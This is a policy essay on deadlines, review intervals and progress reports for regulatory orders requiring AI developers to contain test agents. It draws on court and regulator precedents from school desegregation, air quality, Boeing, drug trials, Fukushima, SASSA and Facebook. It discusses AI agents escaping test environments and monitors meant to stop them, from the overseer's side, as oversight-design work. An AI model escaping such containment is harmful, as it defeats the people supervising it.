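In 2023 Italy's data protection authority gave OpenAI 19 days to publish its privacy notices and more than five months to start using an age check. Those dates roughly matched the difficulty of each job, and the regulator had years of experience with privacy notices. An authority that orders a developer to contain its test agents has little experience to guide it. It will get an untested plan if it sets the date too early, but with a late date the developer may have trained another generation of models by the time the plan arrives.

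### Calendar dates, events and measured capabilities

A calendar date, such as 1 March 2027, is the simplest deadline to enforce, because anyone can tell whether the plan arrived on time. To choose the date well, the authority needs to know how long the work should take. The developer knows this best but has a reason to ask for more time than it needs. The authority can ask to see the developer's internal schedule, compare it with a competitor's, or pick a demanding date and make the developer justify any extension.

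The authority can instead tie the duty to an event, such as the start of a training run, the first use of a new model inside the company or its release to the public. Then it doesn't need to know how long the work takes, because a developer that needs another month can start the training run a month later. But the authority has to learn that the event is about to happen and define it so that the developer can't get around it. Release is easy to define because it happens in public. A training run is harder to define, because a developer could extend an old run, or build a new model through several smaller ones, and argue that nothing new had started. Internal use often grows gradually, from a few researchers to the whole company, so an order could name a more definite event, such as the first use by anyone outside the training team, and require two weeks' notice of it.

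Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the training compute threshold for the most capable models, or of learning that it will cross it. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission should often receive notice before training ends.

The authority can also tie the duty to a measured capability. For example, a developer might have to install stronger isolation once a model can break out of a standard test environment without help. This targets the danger most directly and spares developers whose models are harmless. It also requires the most knowledge, because someone has to design a test for the ability, set a threshold, decide how often to run the test and make sure that the developer tried hard to bring the ability out. If a model crosses the threshold between two tests, the duty comes due after the danger has begun.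 Developers would also have an incentive to avoid testing, as Coglianese and Lazer's example illustrates.

| Trigger | Example | What the authority has to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | File a containment plan by 1 March 2027 | How long the work should take | The plan arrives on time but is poor, or models change before it is due |
| Event | Pass the containment tests before a new model's first internal use | When the event will happen and what counts as one | The developer redefines the event, or never reaches it and leaves an existing fault alone |
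| Measured capability | Add stronger isolation once a model can escape a standard environment | How to measure the ability, and whether the developer tested properly | The test misses the ability or comes too late |

An order can combine them. For example, the workable draft in the second section set a filing date and banned the riskiest tests in the interim.

### "All deliberate speed"

In 1954 the U.S. Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. It dealt with the timing a year later, in a ruling known as *Brown II*. Chief Justice Warren (1955), in *Brown v. Board of Education*, sent the cases back to the lower courts and told them to admit the children to desegregated schools "with all deliberate speed". According to the Library of Congress' *With All Deliberate Speed*, lawyers for the NAACP, the civil rights organisation behind the cases, had proposed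 "forthwith", but Warren preferred Justice Felix Frankfurter's suggestion.

The order was otherwise quite well designed. School authorities had to make a "prompt and reasonable start" and prove that they needed any extra time. Warren listed problems that could justify delay, such as buildings, transport, staffing and school district boundaries, and he ruled out disagreement with the decision as an excuse. The lower courts kept control of the cases and could judge the authorities' plans. But the order set no date for starting or finishing, so nobody could point to a day on which a school board had broken it.

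Progress over the next decade was very slow in much of the South. *Public Education* (Martin, Beis and colleagues, 1964), a staff report to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, found that 34,109 Black pupils in the 11 former Confederate states, or 1.2 per cent of all Black pupils there, attended classes with white pupils in the 1963–64 school year. Only 19.7 per cent of the school districts in those states had begun to desegregate. Mississippi had not desegregated a single elementary or secondary school.

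DocsTeach, the U.S. National Archives' teaching site, says the vagueness of the phrase "all deliberate speed" allowed many states to stall, but that can't be the whole explanation. The border states between North and South worked under the same formula, and 54.8 per cent of Black pupils there were in classes with white pupils by 1963–64. The open-ended date made delay hard to punish where officials were determined not to comply, but it did little harm where they were fairly willing.

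Even a court-ordered deadline could produce little desegregation, as in Birmingham, Alabama. In July 1963 a federal appeals court required the city's school board to submit a desegregation plan by 19 August and to begin carrying it out that September. The board filed its plan on the due date, proposing to consider transfer requests from Black pupils in the final year of high school, process the requests it already had, and send everyone else back to their old schools. It then agreed to admit five Black pupils to three white schools. Alabama's governor sent state troopers to turn them away, and the pupils could attend only after President Kennedy took control of the state's National Guard.

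In June 1964 the appeals court told the lower court to require a new plan with fixed steps. The plan had to cover the first grade and the top three grades in September 1964, the ninth grade a year later, and then one more grade each year in both the elementary and the high schools. Anyone could now tell each September whether the board was late, but the sixth grade, the last to change, would not desegregate until September 1969, more than 14 years after *Brown II*.

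School desegregation across the South sped up after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed federal agencies to withhold money from segregated schools. Federal officials set autumn 1967 as the target for desegregating every grade. In a September 1969 opinion in *Alexander v. Holmes County Board of Education*, Justice Hugo Black attributed the persistence of all-white and all-Black schools largely to the words "all deliberate speed". The following month, the full U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that standard and told school districts to end segregation "at once".

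An order that told an AI developer to secure its test environment "as soon as practicable" would have the same weakness. The developer might well act quickly, especially after an embarrassing escape, but if it didn't, the authority would first have to prove what had been practicable, and the best witnesses would be the developer's own engineers.

### Three plans on time, and two of them unlawful

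The British government met every deadline that courts set for its air-quality plans between 2015 and 2018, but it took almost three and a half years to produce the plan that the first order required.

EU limits on nitrogen dioxide, a harmful gas that comes largely from diesel engines, took effect on 1 January 2010. That year, 40 of the UK's 43 air-quality zones exceeded a limit. A country that missed the deadline had to adopt a plan that would keep the period of excess pollution "as short as possible". In its 2011 plans, the UK government did not expect some zones to comply until 2025, and by 2014 it expected some to still be over the limit after 2030.

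In *R (on the application of ClientEarth) v Secretary of State* (2015), a case brought by an environmental charity, the UK Supreme Court ordered the government to send new plans to the European Commission by 31 December 2015. ClientEarth had asked for the plans within three months, according to Air Quality News (2015), but the court allowed eight. The order also required the government to consult on the plans. The government had already accepted that it needed a new plan, but the judges thought they would be failing in their duty if they relied on its assurances alone.

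The government published the plan on 17 December 2015, two weeks early. ClientEarth went back to court, and in November 2016 a High Court judge found the plan unlawful. In *ClientEarth (No.2) v Secretary of State for the Environment*, Garnham (2016) objected mainly to how officials had chosen their own target date. The plan aimed for compliance by 2020 in most places and by 2025 in London. Officials had chosen 2020 largely because their computer model made projections at five-year intervals. According to an internal document, 2020 was also probably the earliest the EU would move to fine the UK. One official had warned colleagues by email that they should work out the earliest achievable date instead of assuming it had to be 2020.

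The government argued that projections for more years would cost £50,000 and take three months. Garnham thought this was a modest cost for such an urgent problem, and that officials could have allowed for the time when they planned the work. He also found the plan too optimistic in assuming that the newest diesel cars would emit 2.8 times their legal limit, because road tests suggested four times or more. If they emitted five times the limit, 30 zones instead of eight would still exceed the air pollution limit in 2020.

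Garnham said the government should have set its date by first identifying the measures that would cut pollution fastest, working out when each could start, and calculating how much they would achieve and what else was needed. An authority could ask an AI developer for the same reasoning. A developer that says it needs nine months to isolate its test environment should list the quickest safeguards, give the earliest date for each and explain what takes up the remaining time. The authority can question such a schedule without having to produce its own.

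According to the judgment, pollution was falling anyway as drivers replaced old cars, so the later the government set its target date, the less it had to do. AI models, by contrast, are becoming more capable, so a developer that gets a later date will probably face a harder problem by then.

Garnham ordered another plan by 31 July 2017. That spring the government asked for more time because of local and national elections. He allowed a short extension for the draft but kept the final date, and the government published the plan on 26 July. Seven months later, in *Clientearth No.3, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (Garnham, 2018), he accepted most of this plan but ruled that it was unlawful too. His main criticism concerned 45 local authority areas that were over the limit but that the government expected to comply by 2021 without further action. The government had sent most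 of them letters encouraging them to act, but had not required them to do anything.

For those areas, the documents listed measures that councils had carried out, begun, promised or were investigating. Garnham held that such a list was not a plan, because the law required a timetable for the measures and an estimate of how much each would improve air quality. The same test is useful for an AI developer's safety plan. A document that lists ten safeguards without dates or expected results could be filed on time and still fail the test.

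In a separate ruling the same day, *The Queen (on the application of ClientEarth) No.3 v Secretary of State*, Garnham (2018) set a deadline for a supplement that would correct these faults. The government wanted ten months and ClientEarth wanted the supplement by September. Garnham chose 5 October 2018, about seven and a half months away. He reasoned that the government should not get longer for a supplement than earlier orders had allowed for whole plans, and that a plan would be of little use if it arrived after the pollution had fallen by itself. For the second reason, he had already decided not to require studies from 12 of the 45 areas, since those 12 expected to comply that year.

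The judge also let ClientEarth challenge the supplement without first asking for permission to bring a new case. He wrote that the government had shown good faith, but that "good faith, hard work and sincere promises are not enough". The government published the supplement on the day it was due.

Lawsuits took up much of the time between 2015 and 2018 because nobody had the job of checking the earlier plans when they came in. The December 2015 plan stood for more than ten months before a judge quashed it. An order to an AI developer should therefore set deadlines for both the plan and the authority's decision on it. The EU's procedure for X's action plan sets both.

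The air did get cleaner. The number of zones over the annual limit fell from 37 of 43 in 2015 to three in 2025, according to Defra's *Air quality compliance results summary 2025* (2026). London was one of the three, according to Air Quality News' *London back in breach of legal air pollution limits* (2026). Defra, the environment department that had written the plans, cautions against comparing 2025 with earlier years because it has changed its model. Cleaner cars would also have brought some of the improvement without any lawsuit, so the figures do not show how much the court orders achieved.

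### Boeing's 90 days

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 Max 9 above Oregon. Investigators found that bolts were missing after a repair at Boeing's factory. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, capped production of the 737 Max at 38 aircraft a month. At the end of February it also gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan to improve quality and safety. A day earlier, a panel of experts had allowed the company six months, according to the newspaper The Columbian. The FAA didn't say in its statement what it would do if the plan was unsatisfactory.

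The FAA could have written a plan and imposed it, as an analyst pointed out in Fortune (2024). Instead, it had Boeing write the plan and says it gave the company detailed input throughout the 90 days (FAA, 2024). That probably made the short deadline more realistic, because the FAA could object to a weak proposal in March instead of waiting for the finished plan at the end of May.

Mike Whitaker, then the head of the FAA, had asked Boeing to improve its manufacturing and its management of quality and safety, and to encourage employees to raise concerns. In May he said that Boeing's plan covered all of these, Fortune (2024) reported. AVweb's *Boeing Unveils Safety Plan Amid FAA Oversight* lists commitments to more training, stronger anonymous reporting and closer oversight of suppliers.

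Boeing also agreed to track six indicators. Its *Strengthening Safety & Quality* lists them as the share of employees proficient in core skills, the hours spent correcting faulty work from suppliers and from Boeing's own parts division, the number of missing parts per day, the hours of rework on each aircraft in final assembly, the number of unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory, and the number of defects found before delivery. FAA and Boeing managers would meet weekly and monthly to follow the results.

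The 90-day deadline made Boeing submit a plan to the FAA, and the production cap gave it a lasting reason to carry the plan out. Flying's *Boeing Presents Quality Control Improvement Plan to FAA* reports that the FAA would keep the cap until Boeing showed sustained change. The FAA doesn't appear to have published the level Boeing had to reach on each indicator used to measure that change, which made it difficult for outsiders to judge whether Boeing had earned an increase in production.

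The cap of 38 aircraft a month had little effect at first. In May 2024 Boeing was building well below that number, Scripps News reported, and a strike stopped production for weeks that autumn. The cap began to matter in 2025, when Boeing had recovered enough to want to build more. In October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines, the FAA raised the limit to 42. Boeing had been given about three months to write its plan, and it took about 21 months to earn this first increase. It entered 2026 with plans to reach 47 a month later in the year.

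Boeing had to produce good measurements before it could do something it wanted. A capability threshold usually creates the opposite incentive, because a developer that measures a dangerous ability takes on a new duty. An authority could copy the FAA by forbidding a certain kind of test until the developer has shown that its safeguards hold against the model in question. A developer that skipped the measurements could not run the test. Developers would still have a reason to make their results look better than they were, so someone else would have to check them.

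### Drug trials after approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, has for decades set deadlines for work that companies have little reason to finish. It can let a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, under a procedure called accelerated approval. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

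Once the drug is on sale, the company earns money whether or not the trial is finished, and the trial might show that the drug doesn't work. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial when their doctors can already prescribe the drug. In 2022 the inspector general of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services examined the 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval since 1992. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those 104 (34 per cent) had at least one trial past its original planned completion date. Most were late by months or a few years, but four were more than five years late.

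Those figures leave out trials that had already finished, whether early or late, and include others that were not yet due, so they don't show that a third of all confirmatory trials run late. They are still the best broad count, although they are four years old.

In December 2022, Congress required the FDA to set conditions for the trial by the day it approves the drug. These can include a date for completing the trial and targets for enrolling patients. The company must report its progress about every six months until the trial ends. The FDA can also require the trial to be under way before it approves the drug. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA said it would generally count a trial as under way if patients had begun to enrol, the completion date was realistic and the company's plans gave enough assurance of meeting it. The inspector general's count predates these changes, so it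 can't show whether they have worked.

Enrolment targets reveal delays early. If a five-year trial has a single deadline, the FDA may learn only in the fifth year that the company has recruited half the patients it needs. A first-year target would reveal the shortfall four years sooner. An AI developer's containment work can have similar milestones. The developer could list the known escape routes by the end of the first month, block half of them by the end of the second, and have outside testers try to break the containment in the third.

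Before approval, the FDA has the leverage to insist on an early start because the company wants to sell the drug. Italy's regulator had similar leverage before it let ChatGPT return. The comparison with AI is not exact, because delaying a drug can harm patients with a serious disease, and the FDA has to weigh that harm against the value of better evidence. Delaying a risky test of AI agents may also do harm, since such tests can uncover dangers, but it rarely keeps a treatment from anyone who urgently needs it.

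### How often to review a plan

Once a plan is in force, the authority has to decide when to review it. California's SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, and the FRONTIER Act bill would do the same. Whether a year is too long depends on how quickly the models change.

Suppose that a measure of capability doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of

*g* = 2^(*t*/*d*).

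If *d* is four months, the measure grows about 1.7-fold (2^(3/4)) in three months, about 2.8-fold (2^(6/4)) in six months, and 8-fold (2^(12/4)) in twelve months.

The four-month figure comes from research on time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them tasks and records how long each takes a skilled human. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the stricter 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic also gave a figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

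Other estimates differ. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days using only models since 2024, and about 196 days using models since 2019. Over a year, the time horizon would grow about 17-fold at the first rate and less than fourfold at the second.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |
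| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 196 days | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |

The measure also has limits. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest models had reached about that level by spring 2026. Many of the tasks involve software, so they are more relevant to agents that break into computers than to, say, biological weapons. A model that can work on tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous or as likely to escape. Authorities can use the figure as a rough guide to how quickly a safety plan goes out of date, but not as a measure of risk.

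Even so, an annual review looks too slow. If a developer has tested its containment against agents that can usually complete a two-hour task, and that time horizon doubles every four months, its agents could complete a 16-hour task by the next review. They would then have time to try many more ways to escape. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the horizon would grow to about seven hours.

The time between a developer's tests and the next review is usually longer than the interval between reviews, because the tests are already some months old when the authority approves the plan. If the developer ran its tests three months before approval and the next review comes a year after approval, the gap is 15 months. At the four-month doubling rate, that means growth of about 13-fold.

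An authority can also run the calculation backwards. It decides how much growth it can accept between reviews and solves for the interval:

*t* = *d* × log₂ *g*.

If the authority can accept a doubling between reviews, it should review the plan every four months. If it can accept only a 50 per cent increase, it should do so about every ten weeks. With a doubling time of 196 days, these intervals would be about six and a half months and just under four months. The authority can begin with the shorter interval and lengthen it if progress slows.

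Full reviews every ten weeks would be a lot of work. With six developers the authority would have to finish about 30 a year, and the developers' safety staff might spend much of their time preparing for them. The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas capability tends to jump when a new model arrives and to change less in between. A calendar review could come a week before such a jump and miss it completely. It would make more sense to tie the full review to each new model and use the calendar as a backstop. One sentence in an order would do it:

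> The developer shall repeat its containment tests and send the results to the authority before the first internal use of any new model, and at least every four months.

The authority would then need to examine the whole plan only if the tests failed or the developer wanted to change a safeguard. SB 53 already requires summaries at about the right interval, normally every three months.

### Do tight dates reward haste?

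A developer with little time may file whatever is ready, choose the safeguards that are quickest to install and assign its best engineers to writing the document instead of fixing the problem. OpenAI submitted its age-verification plan in Italy on time, but the plan didn't specify a method. Boeing had half the time the experts had thought appropriate. Safety work also goes wrong in ways that only slow testing reveals, so a rushed safeguard could be worse than none if people rely on it.

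A court or regulator can tie a duty to an event instead of a date. If a developer must pass its containment tests before it starts its next training run, the public is no worse off whether that takes three months or a year. Boeing was in this position after May 2024, when it could take as long as it liked to improve its indicators provided it built no more than 38 aircraft a month.

That answer is only partly convincing. The developer may not face a date from the authority, but each week of waiting costs it money and gives its competitors time to catch up. Its staff could feel that pressure more strongly than the threat of a fine. Protection against haste depends on the test the developer has to pass. If the test is hard to pass with a poor safeguard, a developer that hurries will fail and lose more time, but if it is easy, an event-triggered date encourages the developer to rush.

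Faults that already exist need a deadline tied to a calendar date rather than an event. If a developer's only duty were to fix an insecure test environment before the next training run, it could go on using that environment for months. The authority can reduce the risk of haste by splitting the work. It might give the developer two weeks to disconnect the test machines from the internet, which is crude but quick, and four months to design a system that allows useful tests again.

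Event-triggered dates also put the authority under pressure. Once the developer has finished its work and is waiting for approval, each day of review delays training by a day. An understaffed authority could hold up safe work for months, or approve a plan without enough scrutiny because it is tired of complaints. The order therefore has to give the authority a deadline too, and specify what happens if the authority misses it. The developer could reasonably go ahead with a small change to a safeguard that has passed its tests after 30 days without an answer, but it should have to wait for approval before running a test that switches safeguards off.

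## What a progress report contains and how it can mislead

After an order sets deadlines, the authority relies largely on the company's own reports to learn whether the company is meeting them. A report can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. A South African court and the U.S. Federal Trade Commission both accepted reassuring reports about programmes that were failing. American nuclear regulators did better after the Fukushima accident because the reports they received followed a standard form and their inspectors could check the equipment in person.

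### The fields of a useful report

Suppose a developer has promised to detect any agent that leaves its test environment and stop it within ten minutes. It has until 1 June 2027 to do this, and in April it sends the authority a progress report. The table gives two invented versions of one entry from the report.

| Field | Version that tells the reader little | Version that the authority can check |
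|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Improve the monitoring of agents | Detect any agent that leaves the test environment and stop it within 10 minutes, by 1 June 2027 |
| Status | On track | Started: the new monitor runs on 6 of 8 groups of test machines |
| Evidence | Staff have reviewed the system | Logs of 40 staged escapes that outside testers ran in April |
| Measure | Average time to stop an agent: 9 minutes | 38 agents stopped after 1 minute each, one after 22 minutes and one after 5 hours, counted from the first outside connection |
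| Departures from the plan | Nothing significant | A different network filter replaced the one in the plan on 2 March and passed the same test |
| New date | To be confirmed | 15 July, because both slow cases came from machines with the old monitor, which will run no tests until then |
| Signatory | The safety team | A named executive, who declares that the report is true and complete |

The company should copy the milestone word for word from the order, or it may soften the promise a little in each report. A short, fixed list of status terms works better than phrases such as "on track". The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's template for such reports, *Six Month Status Report for the Implementation of Order EA-12-049*, suggests only "not started", "started" and "complete". These terms leave little room for exaggeration, but "started" covers everything from the first meeting to the last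 day of work, so the reader also needs evidence of how far the work has got.

Both versions of the measure use the same 40 tests. The average is (38 × 1 + 22 + 300) ÷ 40 = 9 minutes, which is within the ten-minute limit even though one agent ran uncontrolled for five hours. For a danger like this, the slowest case is usually more informative than the average. The order should therefore specify how to calculate each figure, including when the clock starts.

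A progress report has to give the number of tests as well as the number of failures, even when there were no failures. If each test carried a 3 per cent chance of an escape, a developer would still get through 100 tests without one about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 100 clean tests are reasonable evidence that the escape rate is below about 3 per cent, but not that it is much lower. At a 3 per cent rate, a laboratory that ran 1,000 similar tests a month would have about 30 escapes.

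When a date changes, the authority needs to know whether the final deadline moves too. The NRC's template requires the company to state whether the revised dates affect the final deadline and, if they do, to explain why and ask for relief. The company must also give the date on which its information was current, since a report can spend weeks with managers and lawyers before anyone sends it.

If a named person has to sign the report, they have a personal reason to ask questions before it goes out. They should be senior enough to get answers from the engineers, and should sign a declaration under penalty for any statement they know is false.

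### What the public sees

Some of this information would help an attacker, and some would help a competitor. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers tell only the government about current and planned training runs. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, if those developers contributed their own reports. The proposal covers near misses, which are incidents that could have caused harm but did not. Kolt and colleagues admitted that the categories overlap, because a description of a safeguard can also reveal how a model works.

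The proposal gives less detail on disclosure to the general public. In an order on containment, the authority could publish the milestone, the status, the dates, the main result and the signatory's name, but withhold the details of each escape route. The public could then see that a developer was six weeks late without learning how to get past its filter.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, which at least lets an official check later whether the removed material was dangerous or only embarrassing.

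### The Fukushima orders

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami more than 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant lost the electricity it needed for cooling, and the fuel in three reactors overheated and was damaged. On 12 March 2012 the NRC ordered the operators of American power reactors to prepare for natural disasters worse than the ones their plants were designed to withstand.

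The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) specified what operators had to achieve but left much of the method open. If every reactor on a site lost power at once, the operator had to be able to cool the reactors and the pools of used fuel and to protect the containment buildings. It would first use installed equipment, then portable equipment kept at the plant, and finally supplies from elsewhere. Operators had to submit a plan by 28 February 2013 and report every six months after that. They had to finish within two refuelling cycles of submitting the plan or by 31 December 2016, whichever came first. An operator that could not comply had 20 days to tell the NRC.

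The nuclear industry wrote a guide to complying with the order, which covered what the six-month reports should include. The NRC endorsed the guide with some clarifications. Because operators used the same guide, officials could compare reports from different plants.

One of the first reports, *Six-Month Status Report in Response to March 12, 2012 Commission Order* (Dean, 2013), concerned Calvert Cliffs, a two-reactor plant in Maryland. Dean, a general manager of the company that ran the plant, signed it under penalty of perjury. He reported that the date for developing modifications had slipped from October 2013 to June 2014, and the date for a staffing analysis from January to October 2014. The company still expected to comply fully by November 2016.

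The milestone table in the Calvert Cliffs report had three items marked "complete", all of them documents the company had sent to the NRC: an early status report, the plan, and the report itself. Counting completed milestones would therefore have shown only that the company submitted documents on time.

The list of open questions was much more informative, because it gave reasons. The company had planned to study whether the plant's wells would survive an earthquake. It dropped the study because a portable pump could draw cooling water from Chesapeake Bay instead. It had also calculated that the pressure inside the containment buildings would peak at about 4 pounds per square inch, against a limit of 50, and concluded that the buildings would not need extra cooling. An NRC engineer could check either argument and disagree with it.

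The NRC had the staff to do that, and in August 2013 it set up a special directorate to review the plans. Between November 2013 and February 2014 it sent each operator an evaluation of whether its plan, if carried out, offered a reasonable path to compliance, according to a staff update in the NRC's *Branch Chief Turnover for Tony* (2015), an internal handover file. The evaluation for Nine Mile Point, a two-reactor plant in New York, was 138 pages long, and the NRC (2013) also published a contractor's 55-page technical report on one of the two reactors. Where a plan lacked detail, the staff recorded an open item. Before the first reactor at each site was due to comply, they audited the site to check how the operator had closed those items.

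By the final date of 31 December 2016, 85 of 100 reactors had complied, according to the NRC's *Mitigating Strategies Order (EA-12-049) Compliance Status* (2016). Another 13 had the portable equipment in place but had extensions so that their operators could finish the work together with new containment vents. Of the remaining two, one had closed permanently, and the other had needed more time after its owner dropped its plan to close it.

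All operating reactors had complied by 18 June 2018, according to the NRC's *Post Fukushima Order Implementation Status* (2021), and the NRC finished its inspections for this order a year later. The whole process took more than seven years. The public could follow it on the NRC's website *Plant-Specific Safety Enhancements After Fukushima*, which lists the orders, the operators' responses and the NRC's completion letters for each plant.

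The reports probably worked fairly well because the NRC checked each operator's claims in a written evaluation, an audit and a final inspection, and an inspector could see whether a pump was there and whether the hose fitted. An operator that exaggerated in one report risked being found out within a year or two. But the inspections were meant to verify that equipment and connections were in place, which does not prove that a tired crew could use them during a flood.

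An authority supervising an AI developer could copy the form, the evaluations and the audits, but it could not assume that equipment stays adequate once approved. A pump that an inspector approved in 2015 would still do the same job in 2018, whereas a test environment needs new tests for each more capable model. A containment milestone should therefore go back from "complete" to "started" whenever the developer begins to use a more capable model.

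### The grants that the agency could not pay

Millions of South Africans live on social grants. In 2012 the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) hired a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, to pay them for five years. In a 2013 case known as *AllPay*, the Constitutional Court held that SASSA had awarded the contract unlawfully. Cancelling the contract at once would have stopped the payments, so in April 2014 the court let it continue and told SASSA to look for a new contractor and report every quarter. If SASSA decided not to appoint one, it had 14 days to report whether and when it could pay the grants itself.

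SASSA made that decision in October 2015. On 5 November it filed a report with a list of deliverables and dates, and assured the court that it would be ready when the contract ended on 31 March 2017. On 25 November the judges found that the report complied with their order, and they ended their supervision 16 months before anyone could see whether SASSA would be ready.

The later judgment, the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017), describes what happened next. By 19 April 2016 the project manager knew that SASSA would not be ready. Lawyers SASSA consulted that year warned that it was in trouble and should go to the court. SASSA changed its chief executive twice in 2016, and the minister in charge said she learned of the problem only in October.

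SASSA finally applied to the court on 28 February 2017, a month before the contract was due to end, and withdrew the application the next day on the minister's instructions. When the Chief Justice asked who had decided not to tell the court earlier, SASSA replied that no one had made such a decision.

Black Sash, a human rights organisation, brought the matter back to court. On 17 March 2017 the Constitutional Court of South Africa extended the unlawful contract for another year so that the grants would still be paid. In 2018 it had to extend the contract again, for six months and for cash payments only, and by then it was requiring monthly reports. That September it ordered the former minister, Bathabile Dlamini, to pay 20 per cent of the legal costs herself, according to Politicsweb's *ConCourt ruling on Dlamini, SASSA debacle a victory* (2018).

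SASSA may have believed its report when it filed it. The judges later wrote that the assurance had no foundation, but that they had no legitimate reason to reject it at the time. Their first order had required only a forecast, and they treated the forecast as if it were a result. The order did not require SASSA to tell them if the forecast changed after supervision ended.

The judges corrected this in 2017. The minister and SASSA had to report under oath every three months on whether they had met each date and, if not, why and what they would do about it. They also had to tell the court immediately of any material change. Had those duties applied earlier, the judges would have learned the news of April 2016 almost a year before the contract ended. The court also appointed outsiders to evaluate SASSA's work and report separately.

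### What Facebook's assessors examined

Facebook agreed to an order with the FTC after a dispute over its handling of users' privacy, and the order took effect in 2012. The company had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and hire a qualified, independent professional to assess it (PwC, 2018). PwC, an accounting firm, did the assessments every two years.

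PwC's first assessment involved 15 weeks at Facebook's headquarters and more than 65 meetings, Facebook (2013) told the FTC. The weakness was that PwC relied on management's own description of the privacy programme. Facebook's managers wrote assertions about the programme and listed the controls that supported them, and PwC tested whether those controls were operating. It gave its opinion in 2017 "based upon" the programme that management had described, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

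A company in this position could also choose the standard the assessor applied and change it between assessments. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) adds that the accounting rules PwC followed required only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, so a written policy often counted as evidence. A congressional aide told MLex that assessors checked whether new employees attended privacy training, but not whether those employees followed the rules afterwards.

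Facebook gave makers of phones and other devices access to users' data. In the first assessment, PwC warned that it had found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these companies obeyed its data policies, as Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018) reports. Facebook then replaced the control that PwC had tested with one that required device makers to agree to the data policy. It is much easier to prove that they agreed to the policy than that they followed it. PwC found no exceptions in the next two assessments. The public learned of the original warning only in 2018, from a letter that Facebook had sent to a senator.

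Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, collected data on Facebook users without their permission between 2014 and 2016. The estimate of people affected eventually reached 87 million, according to the *FOIA Cases* page of EPIC, an American privacy group. Facebook's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, but PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 still concluded that the privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance. The public copy of the assessment was heavily redacted, and CBS News could not tell from it whether Facebook had told PwC about the incident.

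A reply from Facebook (2018) shows that in June 2015 FTC staff asked what the latest assessment had covered, especially among companies that Facebook had bought. But MLex reports that press stories about Cambridge Analytica, not a finding by PwC, prompted the FTC's investigation. Similarly, the FTC took action against Google in 2012 after a newspaper revealed that the company was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's browser. PwC approved Google's privacy programme the same year.

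PwC's assessment for 2017 to 2019 did find serious faults at Facebook, including badly managed privacy training and poor vetting of new products, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The scandal was public by then, so it is hard to know whether the programme had worsened or the assessors had become stricter.

In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had repeatedly violated the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. A new order requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests, and forbids relying mainly on what managers say, according to the FTC (2019). The FTC also gained the power to approve and remove the assessor. In a letter obtained by Communications Daily, the FTC's chairman told a member of Congress that the agency had already dropped some assessors who were "insufficiently rigorous" (*FTC Removed Facebook's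 Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor*, 2019).

PwC was asked whether Facebook was operating its listed controls, and its opinions may have been correct on that question. But the FTC needed to know whether outsiders were getting users' data. An AI developer could arrange the same mismatch by having an auditor confirm that its staff follow the safety plan, when the authority wants to know whether AI agents can escape.

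### What AI developers report now

Frontier developers already owe or volunteer several kinds of report, although they report under general laws or their own policies, not under supervisory orders.

The quarterly summaries of internal risks that large developers send to California under SB 53 are confidential. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the summaries do not have to include the underlying test data and that no independent body verifies them. The law also doesn't define which changes to a system require an update before the next summary is due. This matters because a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to other systems at any time, without a release to mark the change.

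An official who reads the summaries can check that they arrive on time, compare each with the previous one, and look for risks that appear in the developer's published plan but not in the summaries. These checks could reveal neglect, but the official cannot recalculate a result from a summary. But SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that lied would take a legal risk.

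Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a more detailed document, a Model Report, when they place one of the most capable models on the market. They must explain why they consider the risk acceptable, describe their tests and safeguards, and include random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. The samples let a reader judge how close a failed attack came to succeeding. For their most capable models, companies generally have to update the report at least every six months.

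Reporting is again weakest before release. For a model that a company uses only internally, Kwon and Casper found the main document available to the AI Office is the company's general safety framework. The framework is a plan and contains few results. Companies must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, so the AI Office could read a detailed account of an escape afterward but might have no earlier report on the test environment.

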